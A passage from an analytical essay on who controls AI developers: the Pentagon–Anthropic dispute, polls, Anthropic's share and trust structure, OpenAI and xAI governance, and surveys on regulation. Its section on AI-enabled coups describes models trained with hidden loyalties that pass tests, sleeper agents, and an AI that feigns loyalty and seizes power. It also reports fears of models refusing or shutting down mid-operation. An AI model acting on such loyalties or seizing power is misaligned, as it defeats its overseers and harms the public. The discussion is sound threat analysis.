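The case for the government starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, whereas Amodei is unelected. Hegseth mixed insults with a serious point when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier may forbid uses that the law allows, companies will make defence policy that nobody voted for. Anthropic's list of forbidden uses happens to be short and popular, but another developer might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally.

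There is also the practical argument that soldiers need to know their equipment will work. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to phone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for an answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses.

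The reliability argument is weaker than it looks for a model already in service. The government first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but dropped the claim when Anthropic explained that it had no such access. It still feared that future versions might contain hidden faults or unwanted refusals. But the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. It also conceded to Lin that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, so the worry also applies to OpenAI's models.

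Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. An aircraft engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a use it hasn't tested without being seen as vetoing the air force's decisions. Anthropic had trained Claude, studied its mistakes and concluded that the model wasn't ready to make lethal decisions alone.

The objection to surveillance needs a different defence, since Claude would probably be quite good at it. Amodei argued that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. Following millions of people used to take so many analysts that it cost too much to do to most people, and legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model that can read everything removes that protection without any change in the law. This is a good argument, but it is also the kind of political judgment that defenders of the government want to leave to elected politicians.

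The arguments are largely compatible, because an elected government can decide what its army does without having a right to any particular company's help. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and if the Pentagon had accepted, the company would have lost little more than a contract. Refusing to buy from a company isn't coercion in any troubling sense, but threatening its business with everyone else is. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

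The exclusion the appeals court upheld falls somewhere between the two. It mostly concerns the military's own purchases, but it also labels an American company a security risk for openly refusing a contract term. Henderson observed that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling because contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, and its members have a stake in how such risks are defined.

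Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to write the limits into law. This would address both the complaint about unelected executives and the one about outdated law. It would also make the limits more durable, since a public that relies on Anthropic's refusal is relying on whoever runs Anthropic. But a Congress that agreed with Hegseth could write "all lawful uses" into law instead.

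### Whether a lawful demand counts as capture

A government can use the law to gain lasting control over an AI developer, so a lawful demand for access can still be an attempt at capture. Such an attempt can even be legitimate, as when a parliament votes to nationalise a railway. Whether a demand counts as attempted capture depends on how much control the state would gain and for how long.

By this test, the "all lawful uses" clause wasn't capture. If Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon would have become a customer with very few restrictions, but Anthropic would still have decided what to train and whom else to supply. The Pentagon might have used Claude to repress people, which would be weaponisation, but weaponisation requires only access to the model.

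The Defense Production Act threat came much closer. A single order to supply an existing model without restrictions would be a forced sale. But models go out of date within months, as the appeals court recognised when it said the military couldn't rely on systems "trapped in amber". To stay current, a government would have to repeat the order for each new version. If a version refused too much, the government would have to tell Anthropic how to train the next one, which would give it lasting control over the company's main decision.

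The supply chain label works differently, because it excludes the developer. Anthropic kept its prohibitions and lost the Pentagon's business. The label could still help the government gain control over other developers if they concluded that refusing would be ruinous and complied. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. Several trade associations told Lin in a brief supporting Anthropic that their members feared similar treatment. One would expect that claim in such a brief, but it is plausible.

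### What Americans thought of the dispute

Several organisations polled Americans on these questions within a month of the ultimatum. ITIF commissioned Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which ran online the day after Hegseth met Amodei. Morning Consult also conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Demand Progress released *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) while campaigning to restrict government surveillance, and Data for Progress conducted the interviews. The polling company Change Research published *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and names no outside sponsor. The Quinnipiac University Poll included two questions on military AI in a general survey about AI.

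| Poll | Date and sample (2026) | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | 25 February; 1,976 US adults | Whether technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on use, even if the government disagrees | 67% yes |
| Morning Consult for ITIF | Same | Whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses, or required to give the military full access for national security | 53% allowed to restrict, 29% required to give access |
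| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March; 2,200 US adults | What the government should do if a company refuses domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons | 41% negotiate, 16% ban the company from US business, 12% require it to allow them, 31% not sure |
| Demand Progress | 6–8 March; 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access | 53% no for military operations, 66% no for analysing citizens' personal data |
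| Change Research | 8–12 March; 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company objects to some military uses | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it anyway |
| Change Research | Same | Which side they aligned with | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March; 1,397 US adults | The military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |
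| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | The military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 45% support, 44% oppose |

ITIF's poll shows that some of the support for companies is soft. Support fell from 67% to 53% when the question weighed a company's right to restrict its product against the military's need for access. It fell from 65% to 43% among Republicans and from 73% to 58% among Democrats, although ITIF's press release describes Democratic support as "largely steady". The trade-off may not explain the whole drop, because the wording also changed from companies having a *responsibility* to set limits to being *allowed* to. People can easily agree that companies should behave responsibly without having considered whether a company or the government would have the final say.

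The same press release reports that 50% of Americans saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach and 35% saw it as necessary. Morning Consult's memo gives those figures for people who were aware of the dispute. Its summary gives 47% and 29%, presumably for the whole sample. Most respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The poll took place two days before the penalties, when they were still only a threat. Hegseth had also suggested compelling a company under emergency laws, which 45% opposed and 35% favoured.

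Americans for Responsible Innovation did not offer respondents the most obvious option, which was to let the company refuse and have the government buy from someone else. Lin said the Pentagon was free to do this. Some respondents who would have preferred that option probably chose negotiation or "not sure". Another 16% wanted to ban the company from doing business in the United States, a harsher penalty than anything Trump or Hegseth ordered.

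Change Research told respondents that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth wanted companies to support national defence "without conditions". That description probably helped Anthropic a little. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, so Change Research is wrong to write that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". Some Trump voters thought a company that takes public money shouldn't dictate how the government uses what it bought, and one compared Anthropic to a fork maker telling customers which hand to eat with.

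Public opinion depends heavily on what the government wants to do with the AI. Demand Progress found 13 points more opposition to forced access for analysing citizens' data than for military operations, and 52% of Republicans opposed access for analysing that data. Quinnipiac found an even split on military surveillance, but its question didn't specify whom the military would be watching and used the reassuring phrase "for security purposes". When ITIF asked about AI-powered *mass* surveillance, 54% called it too dangerous and 30% called it necessary.

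Quinnipiac's survey has the best sampling of the group, with live interviewers calling randomly chosen phone numbers, but it didn't directly measure opinion of Anthropic. Its Generation Z respondents opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. All of the polls took place before any judge had ruled, so they can't show how the court decisions changed opinion.

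### Military AI in nine countries

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons covers the military use of AI that people like least, both in America and elsewhere. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed survey answers from 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, before the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reached its height.

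The researchers asked about six uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. In each set, the AI either advised people, acted with a person's approval or acted on its own. Support was consistently higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the AI became more independent. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. American polls fit this pattern. In ITIF's poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons.

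Opposition to autonomous weapons doesn't seem to turn people against military AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether it is morally wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Those who thought so were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but the belief made little difference to their overall support for the six uses. The best predictor of overall support was thinking that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think that their own army should have a technology if it is dangerous, though the survey can't confirm that.

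This pattern resembles Anthropic's policy, which allowed most military uses and refused autonomous killing. But people in the nine countries may not want a company to decide which uses are allowed. A German who opposes autonomous weapons may think the Bundestag should ban them and a software firm should have no say.

### How people can distrust AI companies and still back one

In ITIF's poll, only 14% picked AI companies as the body they trusted most on decisions about AI, and 25% weren't sure whom to trust. Yet 53% thought the companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, so at least 39% of respondents supported this right without picking AI companies as most trusted. Some of them may still trust the companies somewhat, but other surveys have found low trust, so many probably don't.

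People can back a company they distrust without being inconsistent. Someone who trusts neither their bank nor the police may still want the bank to demand a warrant before it hands over their records, because this protects them even if the bank isn't virtuous. Anthropic was likewise claiming a power to withhold its product from two uses, which takes much less trust to accept than a power to decide how everyone develops AI.

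Just as few people, 14%, put the military first in ITIF's poll. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked how much people trusted the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, 35% answered "no trust at all" and another 26% "not too much". Many of these people probably distrusted both sides of the dispute, and they may have preferred that neither could act without the other.

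Party loyalty probably explains much of the rest. Trump's attack on Anthropic could be the main reason some Democrats sided with the company and some Republicans sided with Hegseth. In Change Research's poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for Anthropic was 64 points, far wider than the gaps in ITIF's questions, which described companies in general. Many of these partisans might well switch sides if a Democratic president punished a developer for refusing to help with something Republicans dislike.

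The dispute should also matter to Maya and Tom, who distrust the same company for opposite reasons. Maya expected the founders to give in when a government pressured them. Anthropic's founders didn't, even though refusing hurt the company considerably, so she has some reason to raise her low rating of their ability. Tom thinks the company would sell anything to anyone, but it turned down a government customer over two uses. He might answer that the refusal brought Anthropic a lot of flattering publicity, which Michael accused it of wanting.

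## Owners, investors and insiders who could take control of a developer

Dario Amodei could turn down the Pentagon because nobody with power over Anthropic overruled him. A new owner could legally have dropped the two prohibitions that same day. Control of a company can pass to a buyer who acquires enough votes, to another company through a merger, or to a lender or supplier so important that the company can't refuse it. A founder may also have had more votes than everyone else from the start, and staff can dictate terms if the company can't replace them.

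### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Each of those shares carries one vote, but their buyers can't outvote two special shares that are not for sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, describes both. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the directors. The other gives a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on whatever goes to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share earns its owner any money. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust elects four directors and three are elected by the general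 vote.

Anthropic's founders control far more of the company than they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million makes up about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven own about 10%. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that any four founders can decide how the founders' company votes. Four people who together own about 6% of Anthropic can therefore win any general vote, even against a rival that has bought every other ordinary share.

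| Feature | Whom it keeps out | Whom it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' share, with 50.1% of general votes | Hostile bidders, activist investors and foreign funds, however many shares they buy | Any four of the seven founders |
| The Trust's share, which elects four of seven directors | Investors or founders who want to run the board alone | The trustees, who choose their own successors |
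| Non-voting shares for business partners | Amazon, Google and other suppliers, as voters | The same suppliers, as lenders and sellers of computing power |
| Staggered three-year terms for directors, once the founders' share lapses | A bidder who wants to replace the whole board at once | Directors who do a bad job, since shareholders must also wait to remove them |

The two special shares protect Anthropic best in combination. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs approval from the board and then the shareholders. A buyer would have to win over the founders and at least one of the Trust's four directors, because the other three directors are not a majority. But if the founders and the Trust agreed on a sale, ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote them.

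The founders might also fall out. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of them can agree on a vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so a bidder with most of the ordinary shares would win. The founders' share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would then serve staggered terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

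The Trust has four members and one empty seat. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Before appointing a new trustee, they must notify a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, because these trustees would probably recognise a bad takeover offer more easily than a dangerous model.

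Vacant board seats can matter as much as the rules in deciding who controls a developer. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from before the share sale, notes that one of the Trust's four seats on the board was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei had the deciding vote if the board split evenly, until the Trust filled the seat.

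The Trust can also be removed. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a "kill switch" in the structure Anthropic had before the sale that let a large enough majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust and dismiss its directors. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees, who have their own class of shares for voting on a few specific matters, side with them. On that reading, the Trust can restrain the founders only when enough employees would refuse to help overrule it.

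### Suppliers with money in the company

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and neither has a vote on general matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, so the cap must either count shares differently or allow exceptions. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would become ordinary voting shares, but all ordinary shares together can carry at most 49.9% of the general vote while the founders' share exists.

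The suppliers' leverage over Anthropic comes mainly from their contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, has offered to lend Anthropic the money to rent it. Rijo puts these loans at up to $42 billion, at 9% interest. He also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A company about to miss a revenue target has a reason to accept a customer it would otherwise turn down.

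For now, Anthropic has enough money to resist pressure from its suppliers. It kept about $117 billion from the share sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after 30 September. Zinner adds that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Resisting would become harder if revenue fell short in later years, when most of the commitments fall due.

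A government could also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers, and a founder's voting share would not protect against that. Amazon and Google, whose computers run Claude, both sell computing services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic would have covered them if taken literally.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has given a non-profit more formal power than Anthropic has given its Trust. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any action related to safety. Fried and Reiter also found that the Foundation had put all but one of its directors on the board of the business. Most of the people who should restrain that board therefore sit on it. This makes OpenAI very hard to buy and leaves its directors answerable to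 few people.

Formal power gave OpenAI's directors little control when it was last tested, in November 2023. The directors of its non-profit had the legal right to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the directors in charge of a company with few employees. The directors took Altman back and soon lost their own positions, although no shares had changed hands. The *Harvard Law Review* (2025) attributes his return to the staff and to Microsoft, which was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier.

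Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors can't remove may do too much as well as too little. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales in Israel in 2021. Its owner, Unilever, overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's kill switch because it gives the guardians a reason to compromise.

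That is a good argument from an investor's point of view, but a mechanism for removing reckless guardians can also remove conscientious ones, which matters to anyone worried about capture. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are only two cases, and they could equally suggest that the guardians had too little power, since the guardians lost both times to people with more practical power. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried's caveat that Anthropic's version is untested. He also expects that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if its structure hurt a share sale. That would mean the Foundation's powers last only while OpenAI doesn't badly need investors to like them.

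xAI, the developer of Grok, has gone the other way. Gadinis (2026), in a law lecture that compares the developers' legal forms, notes that xAI spent about a year as a public benefit corporation and then became an ordinary one, which puts shareholders first. In February 2026 it became part of the rocket company SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) duly lists as xAI's owner. On paper this was a complete change of ownership. In practice Elon Musk, who had founded xAI, also ran SpaceX, so control stayed where it was.

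The merger with SpaceX probably made xAI more vulnerable to government pressure. SpaceX launches satellites for the American military and astronauts for NASA, and the government could threaten those contracts if it wanted something from Grok. Musk might resist, as Amodei did, but he would have much more government business to lose.

### How a few people could seize power with AI

OpenAI's employees got Altman back because the company couldn't work without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of check from companies, governments and armies, and let a small group or even one person seize control of a country. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI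 developers. A plot by a developer's own chief executive wouldn't count as capture, because the chief executive isn't an outside party, but it would be no better for the public.

Their first premise is that such AI would be good enough to make a coup work. Davidson and colleagues argue that a plotter may need to control only a fraction of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. AI could also design new weapons, or hack into robots that an army already uses. This is their reply to the objection that a coup takes more than brilliant planning, since officers, police and judges have to go along with it. The reply is more convincing for a country with one capital and one army command than for the United States, where fifty states have their own governments and police forces, though they think established democracies are also at risk.

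The second premise concerns loyalty. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of the report, points out that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall and workers can strike. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious at first about deploying weapons that put one person's orders above the law, but think that competition with rivals could rush them, and that a powerful head of state could push for systems that put his commands first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports their view. Officials insisted on removing a limit on autonomous killing after Anthropic had told them the model wasn't ready, though they didn't ask for a model that was loyal to Hegseth.

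A developer could build a hidden loyalty to one person into a model. The model would behave well in every test but serve that person's interests when it mattered. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the research staff with AI. He tells these systems to train the next model to be secretly loyal to him, and no other person ever needs to know. That model helps to train its successor, which inherits the loyalty, and several generations later the army buys a version of it.

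Davidson and colleagues argue that a hidden loyalty could go unnoticed even though many people test a model before an army relies on it. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Davidson and colleagues also expect outside testers to struggle if the developer's technology is far ahead of theirs. This is reasonable, but a sleeper agent that researchers build on purpose in a small experiment is very different from a loyalty that survives several generations of training without anyone noticing.

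The plotter also has to be sure that the AI is loyal to him and not just pretending. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that someone who stages such a coup must trust the AI to take power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A model with aims of its own could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but if it didn't, the outcome could be even worse than a human dictatorship.

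The last premise is that a few people could have the most capable AI to themselves. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, lists exclusive access alongside the two kinds of loyalty as the main risk factors. This premise is currently the weakest part of the argument. Several developers are close together at the top of the rankings, and the best open-weight models are about three months behind, so a plotter's opponents would soon have AI nearly as good as the plotter's. Davidson and colleagues reply that rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of developers. They add that a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, in which case a three-month lead might mean a large gap in capability. A leader could also keep the newest model from colleagues on security grounds, which would sound responsible.

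Some defences against outsiders could make it easier for insiders to take control. Confining the weights to a few people makes theft by staff less likely, and offering the most dangerous abilities only to vetted customers makes misuse less likely, but both concentrate power. The founders' share at Anthropic does too, because it protects the company from a hostile buyer by giving control to people whom Davidson and colleagues would count among the possible plotters. The Trust offers some protection, since loops found that Anthropic must notify it before transferring a sufficiently capable model, but this requirement would not alert it to a secret loyalty.

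### When developers capture the government

Many Americans have the opposite worry, of AI companies controlling the government. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), a collection of polls by the progressive group Navigator Research, includes a July 2026 survey of congressional districts that either party could win. In that survey, 23% of people had a favourable view of AI companies and 65% an unfavourable one. When asked about AI chief executives, 65% agreed that they are part of a "corrupt elite" that profits from harmful, addictive products and uses the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement.

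The 65% is hard to interpret because the statement contains several accusations. A parent angry about addictive apps could agree with it without having an opinion about lobbying. Navigator also reports that people think AI companies have too much influence on lawmakers, but that figure comes from a national survey in April. People could pick up to three industries with too much influence over American politics, and 34% picked technology and AI companies, compared with 40% for oil and gas. When Navigator asked about influence over Trump, the figures were 23% and 35%. Someone who thinks AI companies are too powerful, but that oil, banking and drug companies are worse, would have had no choice left for AI companies.

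The remedies for developers capturing the government are nearly the opposite of those for the government capturing developers. Limits on lobbying and a stronger regulator would help if companies were writing their own rules, but a stronger regulator would make things worse if the government were already trying to control the companies. Pollsters seldom distinguish between the two problems. For example, Tech Oversight's question about whether the Trump administration is too close to Big Tech had no suitable answer for people who thought the administration was bullying the companies into serving the administration's interests.

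Sometimes the two directions are hard to separate even in principle. A company that spends heavily to win influence over a president may come to depend on that president's favour, and it is then hard to say which controls the other. After Trump's second inauguration, a North Carolina man who had supported Trump told a Navigator focus group that he began to have doubts when "Elon entered the mix", and that he wasn't sure Musk had people's best interests in mind. His worry could be about a businessman controlling the government, or only about Musk.

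Ratings of individual leaders don't help much with this. Navigator reports that 56% of Americans viewed Musk unfavourably in July 2025. The figure was 52% for Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that December, and 46% for Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, in February 2025. Only 23% viewed Peter Thiel, an investor who mentored Altman, unfavourably in June 2026, but just 8% viewed him favourably, so about two-thirds had no view of him. These polls measured whether people like the men, and two of the four polls are more than a year old. Someone can dislike Musk for his politics or his wealth and still think he would be very hard to pressure.

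People do seem to fear concentrated power when a pollster describes it, since authoritarian control ranked high in Clearer Thinking's study. It would be more useful to ask whom people would least like to control a leading developer: its founders, its largest investors, a foreign fund or their own government. Anthropic's structure offers strong protection against control by a foreign fund, fairly good protection against investors, and almost no protection against its founders.

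## How distrust shapes support for regulation and public control

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't outvote its founders, so the government is the likeliest outside check on them. In the summer of 2026, 68% of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Part of the reason is that people distrust AI companies and want somebody to restrain them. But many Americans also distrust the government, and fear of AI predicts support for restrictions better than distrust of the companies does.

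### How firm the demand is

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer, which gives some idea of how stable this opinion is. The share of all respondents who answered "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a real shift.

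The total can stay steady even when people change their minds, if the changes cancel out. On four other questions, the correlation between people's spring and summer answers was between 0.55 and 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The centre doesn't report this correlation for the regulation question. If it was similar, quite a few people switched answers, and some of them probably hadn't thought much about regulation either time.

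In the summer, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar party gap. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The parties agreed more about what the government should do. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

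Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of 2,000 American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, published the survey. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of advanced AI, one of which mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks".

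Respondents could also support as many approaches as they liked, including conflicting ones. Regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular approaches, although medicines need official approval before sale and most software doesn't. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both. The survey is therefore better evidence that people would accept strict regulation than that they would choose it over all other approaches.

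### Distrust, fear and slowing AI down

To find out whether distrust lies behind these views, researchers have to measure both in the same people, as Bullock and colleagues did in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and for banning some of it, including AI smarter than humans and the data centres that could train it. Each measure was the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Support averaged 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, moderately above the midpoint of 4.

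They then estimated how support varies with each kind of trust, holding constant the other kinds and people's age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The first figure, −0.27, means that support for slowing down is 0.27 SD lower among people whose trust in AI companies is 1 SD higher. That is about 0.4 of a point on the original seven-point scale.

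| 1 SD more of | Slowing down | Bans | Slowing down, with perceived risk held equal | Bans, with perceived risk held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who distrust AI companies support restrictions more, but perceived risk matters much more. Among people who see equal risk in AI, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI development is half as strong, and the link with support for bans disappears. Perhaps distrust of the companies makes AI seem more dangerous, which then makes people want a ban. Or people who already fear AI may distrust whoever builds it. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

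The fear in this study is also broader than fear of misuse. Bullock and colleagues asked whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether robots or AIs may harm the respondent, Americans in general or future generations. They didn't mention criminals, spies or governments. People worried about scammers and people worried about a robot uprising could both agree that AI may harm Americans.

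The measure of trust in companies is the average of a general trust question, a question on whether developers put safety over profits, and a question on whether they can control all current and future versions of an AI. A "yes" to either of the last two counted as 7 and a "no" as 1. If Maya and Tom both gave a 3 for general trust, and Maya answered yes only to the safety question while Tom answered yes only to the control question, both would average 3.7.

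The question about control comes closest to the fear of losing systems to outsiders, since developers no longer control a stolen copy of their model. Most respondents were probably picturing a disobedient machine, though. Bullock and colleagues report an average of 4.84 for this question, the same as for a question about governments. This looks like a copying error, because their average for the whole measure implies about 3.4 for the control question, which would mean that more people answered no than yes. The data are public, so another researcher could test whether doubts about control and doubts about motives predict support for restrictions equally well.

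Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. This is because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. Trust in governments had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in AI companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose a slowdown. But when people had the same level of trust in the companies and the same level of trust in AI, those who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowing down.

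Even then, the link is weak when trust in government is measured only by asking people whether they trust governments. The coefficient is 0.09, compared with 0.23 for a measure that adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Believing that regulation would work therefore seems to matter more than general trust in government.

### A seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger survey from December 2025 of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. It included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages with randomly varied features.

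Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). For example, a person might choose between national safety rules written by the government and national innovation rules written by firms. Someone who picks the safety rules may like their purpose or their author, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. The features were combined at random, so across all 256,302 proposals, safety rules were no more likely than innovation rules to come from governments. If people choose safety rules more often overall, the purpose must be the reason.

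People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. Having governments write the rules and making the rules international each raised support by only about 3 points. Together these estimates imply that people would choose international safety rules written by governments about 59% of the time, and national innovation rules written by firms about 41% of the time. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results. The preference for safety may be weaker in practice, because respondents could choose it without giving up anything specific, such as a cheaper product or a new medicine.

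The preference for government rules is fragile. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second subject people considered than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. It averaged only 2.9 points across all three, so it must have been about half a point in the first. People may have needed time to think about who should write the rules, or they may have started choosing by habit. The preference for safety did not clearly change with order.

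Countries also differed over who should write the rules. Government authorship added about 10 points in China and 3 in the United States, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference about who should write workplace rules, but they favoured governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Since police forces and armies are part of the state, people were choosing to let governments regulate their own use of AI.

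The experiment varied the proposals at random, but it couldn't vary how much people trust companies. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore used ordinary survey questions to ask how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation", and how much confidence they had in technology companies. Other things being equal, people with high confidence scored 0.13 points higher on the regulation question than people with low confidence. That difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range is −0.02 to 0.29.

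A second version of the analysis counted only whether people agreed or not. In that version, people with high confidence had about 1.3 times the odds of agreeing, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg emphasise the first version and conclude that trust in technology firms is not significantly associated with support for regulation. Neither version matches Bullock's survey, in which people who trusted the companies were less supportive of restrictions.

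### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement exists in the unadjusted figures too, so the two teams' different adjustments can't explain it. Trust in companies had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI down in the survey by Bullock and colleagues, and 0.04 with support for regulation in the one by Lundgren and Tallberg. Yet its correlations with perceived risk were similar in the two surveys, at −0.39 and −0.37.

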